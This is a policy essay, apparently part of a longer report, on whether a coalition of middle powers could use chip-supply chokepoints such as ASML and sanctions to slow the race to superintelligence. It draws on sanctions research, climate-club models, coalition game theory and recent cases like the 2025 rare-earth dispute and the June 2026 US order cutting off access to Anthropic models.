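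### American parts and American law

The US government already has power over most of these chokepoints. Its *foreign direct product rule* lets the Commerce Department restrict the sale of products made abroad with American technology or software. This covers almost all advanced chips, because the companies that design and make them use American tools. The de minimis rule usually exempts foreign goods if American content makes up less than 25% of their value, but the department can lower that limit to zero, which lets it restrict a product that contains even one American part.

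For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials who negotiated over ASML's sales to China, to test how much power the company gives the Netherlands. The United States restricted its own chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and pressed the Dutch to follow. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and restricted their most advanced immersion machines that June. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to older ASML models containing any American parts, and the Dutch matched that control in September 2024. In December 2024 the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

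American firms accepted costs first, and China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 while deliveries continued. Both look like signs of Dutch leverage, but Dylan finds that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance and that the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington complained about the shipments. The Biden administration held back the foreign direct product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table", mainly because it valued its alliances. No former American official named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

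ASML's supply chain explains much of this confidence. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, and the company builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If Washington withheld these, ASML might be unable to make EUV machines for anyone. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power real leverage only if the stronger country cannot easily replace the product, the stronger country would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power, and the middle power can survive the retaliation for long enough. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* disagrees, arguing that America does not control the most important lever in its contest with China, but it acknowledges that the Netherlands gave up billions of dollars in Chinese sales to stay aligned with Washington.

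Dylan's evidence is persuasive about past negotiations, but it applies less directly to a safety embargo. The United States then wanted ASML to sell less, and its export rules are good at preventing sales, but they cannot make the Netherlands deliver a machine. If the Dutch stopped supplying chipmakers and the United States responded by withholding parts, the world would make fewer AI chips. That would be disastrous for a country that wanted better access to AI, but it would partly achieve the aim of a coalition trying to slow AI. A threat to cut off chipmakers is therefore somewhat more credible from a safety coalition, provided that the other members help pay for the damage to the Netherlands.

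If Taiwan and South Korea restricted chip sales to the United States, they would risk losing American protection as well as revenue. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and relies on the prospect of American help if China attacks. Many Taiwanese also hope that the world's need for their chips gives other countries a reason to defend them, and an embargo on American customers would remove much of that reason. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and depends on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea. Both governments already restrict sales to China, with Washington's approval.

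A coalition would therefore find it far easier to sanction China than the United States. But sanctioning only China would help the United States win the race, and China could reasonably see the coalition as siding with the United States. To appear neutral, the members would have to start with the measures they find hardest, those against the United States.

### When chokepoints matter most

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) examines how the value of a chokepoint depends on how AI develops. It considers two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or openly available alternatives. Together they produce four scenarios, called "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

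In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of computing power produce rapid AI progress, the leading companies keep rivals from copying their models, and the United States stays ahead in chips and pulls away from China. The US government then has the means and the motive to restrict foreign access to the best systems. A place in the supply chain may be a middle power's best protection, because it gives the United States a reason not to cut that country off. According to the Carnegie analysis, chokepoints are likely to be useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

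Winter-Levy and colleagues are mainly concerned with access to AI, so their conclusion needs some adjustment for a coalition that wants to stop AI development. A large gap between the best models and cheap ones helps the coalition, because dangerous ability then depends on scarce chips and a few companies. If cheap models came close to the best ones, many more developers could do dangerous work with hardware they already owned. Fast progress helps less, because it makes an embargo more valuable but leaves less time for it to work. In Chokepoint World, a company could build superintelligence before an embargo on chipmaking machines had reduced its supply of chips.

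*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the EA Forum, is more pessimistic. Its author thinks that measures on chip production will come too late if AI takes off quickly, and that if AI develops gradually, countries will gain more from adopting it well than from controlling who makes the chips. The post is about keeping an advantage over China, so the second point matters less here, because a slow race to superintelligence would give an embargo more time to work. The first point is much harder to answer, and it means that the coalition would have to withhold chipmaking machines years before the danger was obvious.

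### Countries with chokepoints and countries with numbers

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have most of the chokepoints outside the United States and China. Together they have about 11% of world GDP and less than 4% of world population, so they would meet neither of the 20% conditions for the middle-power agreement to take effect, although no other five potential members could do as much to slow frontier AI. None of the five belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, and Singapore is the only Movement member on Astralis Foundation's longer list of middle powers.

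The two groups would need each other, but the costs would fall unevenly. Ghana and Nepal could vote to halt exports of chipmaking machines without losing any export orders. The Netherlands would lose much of the income of its most valuable company, and would probably want compensation from members that could not afford it. Dutch and Korean voters might also ask why countries with so little to lose should help decide when to start the embargo.

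Some Non-Aligned members have more to withhold. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, and Singapore makes memory chips. The Gulf states have money, electricity and a growing number of data centres, and India has a huge market and many engineers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes emerging economies as increasingly important partners, customers and suppliers in AI. But these countries are unusual among the movement's roughly 120 members, and several of them depend on American chips or investment for their AI plans.

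A typical member would have almost nothing that an AI company needs, so its most useful contribution would be to stop others from evading the embargo. It could refuse to host data centres for companies escaping limits elsewhere, and its customs officers could check for banned chips bound for other countries. These tasks would become more important as the embargo tightened, because a developer that could not train in one country would look for another. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, which is large relative to their economies. The richer members would probably have to pay for it.

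## How often do sanctions change a powerful country's policy?

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about 4% to 56%, mostly because researchers define success differently and include different cases. None of these figures describes what an AI coalition would attempt, because large countries have usually sanctioned much smaller ones. In the median case of the best-known study, the economy of the *sender* (the country imposing sanctions) was almost 105 times as large as that of the *target*. The EU, India, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Australia and the UK together have an economy only about 1.3 times as large as America's and twice as large as China's.

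### Four sets of cases

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains 174 case studies of sanctions from 1914 to 2000. Some cases had several targets or goals, which gave 204 observations. The researchers scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got what it wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a case could count as a success even if the sender only partly achieved its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution. By this standard, 70 of the 204 observations (34%) were successes.

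In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition had counted as successes. Pape credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or used, and had no more believable reason for conceding. Five cases met these criteria. Of the other 35, force had settled 18, the target had conceded nothing in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear. Biafra, for example, surrendered after Nigeria's blockade, but also after 200,000 Nigerian troops arrived. The reason Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 is more debatable. The original study credited American economic pressure, while Pape credits a Soviet nuclear threat.

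Five out of 115 is about 4%, but that figure is probably too low. Pape rechecked only the successes, so his corrections could only reduce the count, and the 115 still include cases that he says were not sanctions. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed the recoding, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Much of the dispute is about what counts as a success rather than about the facts. Pape asks whether sanctions can work alone, while Hufbauer and colleagues also count cases where sanctions helped an army or a coup.

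Both studies mostly cover imposed sanctions, which leaves out many targets that gave in to a threat. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, also searched news archives for threats. They found 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The target gave in at least partly in 384 cases, or 576 if negotiated settlements count as successes. The researchers had no final outcome for 388 cases, which were still ongoing or had unclear records. Excluding these raises the success rate considerably.

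The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and excludes sanctions that were only threatened (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, 2025). It records a result for each goal that a government stated, based on official announcements, mostly from the government that imposed the sanctions. The New York Times (2022) reported from an earlier version that these governments had at least partly achieved about half of their goals. That figure may well be too high, because a government that wants to end an embargo has a reason to announce that it worked.

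| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pape | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | Target conceded, with no better explanation | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, all cases | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | Target gave in at least partly | 27% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204, from 1914 to 2000 | Sanctions helped to achieve part of the goal | 34% |
| Global Sanctions Data Base, 2022 analysis | Imposed sanctions since 1950 | Sender achieved part of a stated goal | About 50% |
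| Morgan and colleagues, known outcomes only | 1,024, from 1945 to 2005 | Target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 56% |

Almost half of the sanctions cases that Morgan and colleagues collected are trade disputes, in which a country might give way over a tariff to protect its exports. The United States is the most frequent target, with 103 cases, and China has about 45. So countries do sanction superpowers, but the outcomes of disputes over beef or steel are poor evidence of whether sanctions could change a superpower's policy on superintelligence.

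### What goes with success

Sanctions worked best when the sender asked for little. In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues studied, modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, while larger demands together succeeded about 30% of the time. The larger demands included disrupting a minor military adventure, which succeeded only 21% of the time.

Successful sanctions also cost the target more, an average of 3.3% of national income against 1.6% for failed ones (excluding the extreme case of Iraq in the 1990s). For sanctions seeking major policy changes, the averages were 5.5% and 0.7%. A 5.5% loss for the United States would be about $1.7 trillion a year. That is more than twice what the five biggest American technology companies plan to invest in 2026, and the coalition's measures would mainly target one industry. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) puts the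 success rate of most narrowly targeted sanctions, including those on single sectors, at about 20%, half the rate it gives for conventional sanctions.

Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where sender and target had been on cordial terms, but in only 19% where they had been hostile. Most of the successes against hostile targets also involved military force or the threat of it. Friendly targets usually gave in because they had more to lose from the dispute. If American allies sanctioned the United States, they would probably have more to lose than it would, so the higher success rate against friendly targets may not apply to them.

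Hufbauer and colleagues advise imposing full sanctions quickly, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public. The middle-power agreement would instead escalate in steps. That makes it easier for cautious governments to join, but it would give the United States and China years to replace Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips.

These patterns come from a few hundred very different episodes, and some are based on only a few cases. When Hufbauer and colleagues tested several factors together, many were no longer statistically significant. The results for the difficulty of the goal and the cost to the target were more robust than most.

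### Do more countries help?

The case for a sanctions bloc rests on the assumption that sanctions work better when more countries impose them, since a target can replace one lost supplier more easily than ten. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) likewise assumes that a country usually needs others to join its sanctions, and examines how it persuades them.

The early data did not support the idea that sanctions work better when more countries join. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tested possible reasons using the cases of Hufbauer and colleagues. Some tests excluded cases that regular military force had ended. Drezner found little support for the explanation that countries seek partners only for the hardest disputes, or that a coalition agrees on a position too rigid for compromise. Smuggling was not the main problem either, because targets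 lost more income when more countries cooperated.

The best explanation was backsliding, Drezner's term for a government joining the sanctions and later abandoning them. A target that expects backsliding can wait for the sanctions to weaken. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States stopped selling it extra grain. Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina promised not to fill the gap. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina pulled out. Australia and Canada then sold more as well, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan ended the embargo in 1981.

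Coalitions did better when an international organisation backed the sanctions. In Drezner's model of how much the target concedes, each step up a four-point scale of cooperation lowers the estimated concession by 0.59 without such backing and raises it by about 0.32 with it. The units have no everyday meaning, so only the signs and relative sizes matter. The estimates also include a fixed penalty for an organisation's involvement, though it could be due to chance. If the penalty is real, a coalition would need at least the third step, "modest" cooperation, to outperform a country acting alone. Only 24 cases had an organisation's support, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

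Larger datasets have produced more favorable results for coalitions. Bapat and Morgan (2009) found that sanctions by several countries worked more often than sanctions by one, depending on how many issues were in dispute and whether an institution took part. In Morgan and colleagues' updated data, the success rates are 51% for groups and 31% for single countries. Hufbauer and colleagues had earlier found that cooperation was associated with failure. In their 2007 edition, they found no overall difference in cooperation between successes and failures, but when the demand was large, successful cases involved more cooperation.

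The dispute remains open, but the studies agree more than their headline results suggest. They agree that a coalition should make one clear demand and have a durable organisation behind it.

The proposed AI coalition would have a treaty and an inspection body, which is better than the loose promises of 1980. But Drezner thinks organisations hold coalitions together partly because governments don't want to weaken a body that gives them other benefits. A new AI body would offer few other benefits at first. Morgan and colleagues also suggest that joint sanctions became more common and more successful after the Cold War because the great powers were cooperating. A coalition against both of today's great powers would not have that cooperation.

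### Arab oil, 1973

The closest precedent for smaller states sanctioning a superpower is the Arab oil embargo. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands. They wanted the two countries to stop supporting Israel, and wanted Israel to leave the land it had occupied in 1967.

The producers had an excellent chokepoint, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. But oil companies sent Arab oil to other customers and non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries, which spread the shortage among all importers. Hufbauer and colleagues estimated in their 1990 edition that the embargo cost the two targets only 0.4% of national income. High prices did wider damage, to friendly and hostile countries alike.

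Most of the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, after five months. Hufbauer and colleagues counted it as a success, but Pape counted it as a failure because neither target changed its policy towards Israel as demanded. Pape's reading seems to fit the stated demand better, although the embargo gave American diplomats another reason to arrange Israeli withdrawals from some of the front lines.

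The 1973 Arab oil embargo had more effect on countries that were not its main targets. That November, the European Community and Japan, which relied much more heavily on Arab oil than the United States did, both issued statements closer to the Arab position. An AI embargo might similarly bring dependent countries into the coalition while the United States and China held out.

### Russia since 2022

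After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted much of Russia's trade. They wanted Russia to end the invasion and withdraw. The coalition was much richer than Russia and included a superpower.

Yalcin and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the sanctions had reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with countries that did not. American and Canadian sanctions had the most effect, and British and Japanese sanctions the least. Even within the EU, which adopts sanctions jointly, trade fell much more for Sweden, Czechia and Poland than for Malta, Estonia and Latvia.

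Russia made up much of the loss elsewhere. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) quotes figures showing that China and India's combined share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26% in 2021 to almost 75% in early 2023. Yalcin and colleagues find that trading with China, India and Turkey also became cheaper for Russia, possibly by enough to outweigh what it lost.

More than four years of sanctions have not made Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that in 2022 scholars agreed almost unanimously that the sanctions would do serious economic damage but would not make Russia leave. Leaders who have accepted the losses of a war to get something are unlikely to give it up over lost trade.

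An AI coalition would have one advantage over the coalition against Russia, because few countries can make advanced lithography machines. China or the United States could not easily find another seller, whereas Russia could look for oil buyers in many countries. The AI coalition would have the same trouble with uneven enforcement, and most versions of it would need India, which kept buying Russian oil.

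### China's rare earths, 2025

China's use of rare earths against the United States in 2025 is the best recent evidence that a chokepoint can change a superpower's policy. In April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. It wanted the United States to withdraw the tariffs, and later also to relax its technology controls.

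Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. Buyers had stocks and a few other suppliers, but almost no one outside China refined the heavier rare earths. The US government began paying for American mines and magnet factories, which would take years to replace Chinese supply.

The two governments cut their tariffs in May and agreed in June to ease their controls. But in the autumn, the United States extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and China announced much wider rare-earth controls. On 30 October, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China had won real concessions in less than seven months, though substantial tariffs and the main American controls on advanced chips remained.

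The demand was much smaller than an AI coalition's would be, since Trump could lower a tariff and raise it again the next year. Pape would probably class most of the episode as a trade war and leave it out of the count. China could also withstand American retaliation that the Netherlands could not. The case shows that a narrow shortage can quickly bring a superpower to negotiate, but not that it could make one abandon a weapon or an AI programme.

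### The demand on AI

In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the categories closest to an AI embargo are sanctions meant to weaken a rival's military potential and those meant to force other major policy changes. These succeeded in 19 of 62 cases, or 31%, but the researchers add that such sanctions rarely achieved even a modest part of the goal without force or the threat of it. Many of the targets were also far weaker than the United States or China.

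A government will give in to sanctions when it expects them to cost more than the policy is worth. Let *V* be the policy's value to the government, *S* the cost of lasting sanctions, and *q* the chance that they last. If short-lived sanctions cost little, the government gives in roughly when *qS* > *V*. An AI safety coalition of middle powers could impose only a limited *S* on the large economies it would target, and past backsliding suggests that *q* would be low. *V* could be enormous if leaders believe that superintelligence would give them, or their rival, lasting power over everyone else.

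The coalition would have the most influence over *V*. A superpower that stops alone may lose the race, so it would give up much less if it had to stop only when its rival did too. Hufbauer and colleagues find that promises can help where penalties alone are not enough, as when Libya gave up its weapons programmes in return for relief from sanctions. For the United States and China, the most valuable promise would probably be reliable inspection of the other, which the coalition cannot provide without access to both.

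### How long sanctions take

Half of the cases collected by Morgan and colleagues ended within a year, and the average length was 2.43 years. Those figures include threats and trade disputes, and leave out cases with no known end date. In the more serious cases collected by Hufbauer and colleagues, successful sanctions lasted an average of 4.4 years and failed ones 8.4 years.

AI changes a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour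 in March 2025.

The table extends that pace over the length of typical sanctions. It does the same with the slower seven-month doubling time that METR had found for 2019 to 2025.

| Length of sanctions | Growth if time horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (half of Morgan and colleagues' cases had ended) | 10 times | 3 times |
| 2.43 years (their average) | 270 times | 18 times |
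| 4.4 years (average success in Hufbauer and colleagues' cases) | 26,000 times | 190 times |

At the faster pace, a model that can do 27 hours of work today could do more than three years of full-time work by the end of an average case. The largest numbers are only rough guides. METR (2026) warned in January that its estimates were very uncertain and depended on the choice of tasks, and that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November results showed no slowdown yet. An embargo might also slow the trend, but only once chip supplies ran down.

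Forecasts of more general abilities differ by decades. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to the news site Digg. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming such AI arrives this century. Even slow sanctions would have time to work if that panel is right, but if Legg is right, a coalition that began negotiating its treaty today might not impose its first embargo until after AGI had arrived.

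### Threats and delay

One reply is that the coalition should threaten sanctions early and hope never to impose them. Morgan and colleagues found 576 successes and settlements, 262 of them at the threat stage. Cases that never went beyond a threat ended in success or settlement 46% of the time, compared with 37% for cases where the sender imposed sanctions. Threats probably look more effective partly because the targets most willing to give in do so first, leaving the stubborn ones to face sanctions.

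The coalition's red lines would also be unusual in being a standing threat against every country. Morgan and colleagues counted such threats only if a particular country was already breaking the rule or later broke it, because counting every law-abiding country as a success would have exaggerated how often threats work. Their data are therefore little help in judging how well a standing threat deters. The coalition's threat would work best before leaders thought superintelligence was close, and leaders in the United States and China may already think it is.

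Another reply is that an embargo could be worthwhile even if it persuaded nobody. Pape distinguishes sanctions from a *strategic embargo*, which denies a rival particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military strength. Western governments did this during the Cold War by restricting the technology they sold to the Soviet Union. On that view, the coalition should judge an embargo by how many months it would gain and what it would do with them, rather than by the success rates of sanctions. A year's delay could be valuable if it gave researchers time to make AI safer or gave voters in the two countries time to demand a treaty.

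The two aims can conflict, however. To change a government's mind, the coalition has to offer to end the embargo in return for concessions, but ending it would restore the supplies it was meant to deny. An embargo meant only to delay would give the target a strong reason to build its own machines and no reason to concede.

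## Would members stay in once they were punished for joining?

An embargo that delayed superintelligence would benefit every country, including those that took no part. Brazil, for example, would benefit from a year's delay whether or not it joined, and by staying out it could keep its normal trade with the United States. Economists call this *free-riding*, which means enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. It gives outsiders a reason not to join and members a reason for *defection*, which means leaving the coalition or quietly failing to apply its measures.

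### When staying out pays

No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep a treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties would last without one. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In both of Barrett's models, one of them an endlessly repeated game, such agreements achieve little when many countries share an environmental resource. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, similarly concludes that cooperation among a great many countries lasts only when they have little to gain from it. One of its successful examples, the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, involved four countries.

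An invented example shows why large coalitions are hard to sustain. Suppose that each member's restraint brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including the member itself, but the member loses 3.5 by restraining itself. The members decide together, and go ahead only if they would gain as a group. Three members would each receive 3 and lose 3.5, so they wouldn't go ahead. Four members would each receive 4 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

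A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would abandon restraint too, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to zero. But a fifth country gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 (5 − 3.5) by joining. So it stays out, as does every other non-member, even in a world of 100 countries where universal restraint would give each country 96.5.

Each member could also impose a penalty of 0.25 on every outsider, for example by refusing to sell it chips. If there are already *n* members, an outsider then gets *n* − 0.25*n* by staying out and *n* + 1 − 3.5 by joining. Joining is better when 0.25*n* > 2.5, so there must already be more than 10 members. If the target's retaliation lowers each member's payoff by another 1, the condition becomes 0.25*n* > 3.5, which requires more than 14.

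| Members already in | Stay out, no penalties | Stay out, with penalties | Join, no retaliation | Join, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 14 | 14 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

The penalties create a tipping point in the coalition's size. A coalition above it attracts everyone else, while one below it shrinks to a small core. Retaliation raises the tipping point, and it also raises the smallest worthwhile coalition from four members to five. The activation threshold could help the coalition get past the tipping point, but the proposed 20% conditions are round numbers, and the real tipping point could easily be higher.

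The model greatly simplifies by assuming that countries are identical and decide only once, that penalties don't hurt the countries that impose them, and that every new member adds the same benefit. In an AI coalition, few members would have a frontier project to stop, so their "restraint" would mostly mean giving up trade. The benefit would depend on whether this slowed the United States and China.

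Countries also differ enormously in how much they could contribute, which may make the most important members more reliable. If the embargo would collapse without Dutch machines, the Netherlands cannot leave and still benefit from the delay, just as no member of the coalition of four can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. Ghana could leave without affecting the embargo much, so it has more reason to free-ride. But the Netherlands' importance also gives the targets more reason to put pressure on it.

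### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses data on real economies to test penalties on outsiders. Members of the proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, each acting only in the interest of its own income. A region weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the climate damage it avoids and its gains or losses from the tariffs.

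Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each combination, a search program looked for a set of members that no group of regions would want to change, and it found one in all but six cases.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the model with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that did not penalise outsiders. That coalition collapsed in every simulation.

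At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% or more produced full participation. In one example, the United States was deciding whether to join a club with a $25 carbon price that already included the other high-income countries. Without a tariff, joining would have cost it $8.2 billion a year, but with a 4% tariff it would have gained $44.1 billion.

The club worked less well when its target carbon price was higher. At $50 a ton, it needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve most of the possible benefit. At $100, many regions preferred to pay the tariff because cutting emissions was so expensive. With medium tariffs, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price than a target of $50.

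Joining became more expensive as the target price rose, but the tariff on outsiders did not rise with it. An AI coalition would require much more of some countries than of others. Chile has no superintelligence project to give up, so a modest penalty might persuade it to join, provided the countries targeted by the coalition did not retaliate. The United States and China would have to give up what they may see as the most valuable technology in history. The climate club is therefore better evidence that penalties could recruit other middle powers than that they could persuade either superpower.

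Even for recruiting middle powers, Nordhaus makes two assumptions that an AI coalition could not. In the model, a small tariff benefits the country that charges it, so members want to apply the penalty, whereas an export ban usually costs the seller money. Nordhaus draws the same contrast, noting that European sanctions on Russian energy companies would probably hurt European consumers too. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes amending international trade law to forbid it. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to accept such an amendment if they faced sanctions themselves.

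The model also leaves out catastrophes. Nordhaus suggests that if damage became unlimited beyond some threshold, a coalition might survive one country's departure but not several countries joining and leaving. The threshold case is closer to superintelligence, where a coalition that almost prevents a disaster may achieve nothing.

### Pressing members one at a time

In the worked example, retaliation hits every member equally, but a superpower could direct it at one member. Suppose the coalition has 20 members. If retaliation left each member 1 worse off, a total loss of 20, nobody would leave, because a member would get 15.5 inside and 14.25 outside. But if the superpower threatened only one member, a threatened loss of more than 2.25 would make leaving the better choice. A threatened loss of just over 2 would then be enough to make the next member leave, and just over 1.75 the one after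 that, because each departure leaves fewer countries to penalise those outside. Once the coalition had shrunk to 10, its members would start to leave without any threat.

This is also cheap for the target, since it need not carry out a threat that works.

Canada gave way to a threat of this kind in 2025. Its 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users would have fallen mostly on American companies, and the first payments, covering several years, were due on 30 June. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks and promised new tariffs. Two days later, Canada announced it would abandon the tax. France and the UK had similar taxes, but they had no agreement with Canada to defend them together.

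The concession did not protect Canada for long. On 1 August, the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. A government deciding whether to leave an AI coalition might conclude that giving in achieves little. But Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and it gave up only a tax. It might have held out longer over something it considered a threat to its survival.

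China put similar pressure on the Netherlands later that year. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's major decisions because it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70% of the chips it makes in Europe. Carmakers in several countries warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America.

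China began allowing exports again in November, after Trump and Xi Jinping reached a wider trade truce. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. This was only a partial retreat, because they could still reinstate the order and a Dutch court's separate suspension of the chief executive stayed in force.

The Nexperia dispute is a more worrying precedent for a coalition than the Canadian tax, because much of the damage fell on countries other than the Netherlands. German and Japanese carmakers depended on the chips, so their governments had reason to want a quick settlement. A superpower could similarly punish one member of an AI coalition in a way that led the other members to urge that country to give in. The Dutch also had to wait for relief while the United States and China negotiated.

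### The June 2026 cut-off

The US could retaliate by restricting access to American AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. By several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company could not easily separate its users by nationality, it switched both models off for every customer.

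According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. It considered the order an overreaction because the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

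Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and the company said it would start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

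Washington was worried about misuse, including by military intelligence services in China and Russia, and was not punishing anyone's foreign policy. But allies lost access too. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. When access began to return, American organisations were the first to benefit.

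A deliberate punishment would probably be easier to apply. AI companies already refuse customers in some countries, so Washington could have them cut off the Netherlands without switching anything off in Texas. It could also offer access to any government that left the coalition, and the United States would give up almost nothing by doing so.

This threat would be much weaker once members had applied the coalition's own limits on imported AI services, because Washington cannot withdraw a model that Dutch companies have already stopped using. But by then members would already have suffered the losses from restricting those services. They would be most vulnerable while negotiating the agreement, when their hospitals and ministries still relied on American models. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman's column in The Straits Times, describes smaller nations as already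 dangerously dependent and predicts that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

### Penalties for leaving, and belief in the danger

These cases support an obvious objection to the middle-power agreement, which assumes that members will absorb retaliation together. Washington can press each member separately and make early defection attractive. The agreement's proponents accept that this is a good point and that the first version of their proposal did not address it. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect.

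In the worked example, an exit penalty of 3 would raise the threat needed to make the first of 20 members leave from 2.25 to 5.25. MIRI's treaty proposal cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then faced crippling sanctions from most of the world. But North Korea stayed out and kept its weapons. The United States and China both voted for UN sanctions against it, whereas if South Korea left an AI coalition under American pressure, the remaining members would have to punish it alone, and the United States would have a strong reason to help it.

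The penalty might also make countries less willing to sign. A cautious government would worry that if a superpower forced it out, both the superpower and the bloc would punish it. A mild penalty, such as losing access to shared computing centres or to a compensation fund, would deter fewer defections but would be easier to accept and impose.

The proposal relies more on conviction. It argues that the agreement needs leaders who deeply believe superintelligence is dangerous, including because it could let one superpower dominate everyone permanently. Weaker motives might fail under pressure, but a government would be hard to tempt out of the agreement if it believed that even the best outcome of the race would leave its state dismantled.

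This is a reasonable answer to bribery, since better trade terms are worth little to a country that expects to disappear. It is a weaker answer to free-riding, because a government can be terrified of superintelligence and still leave if it thinks the embargo will continue without it. Fear would therefore be more likely to keep the Netherlands in the bloc than a member whose departure would change little.

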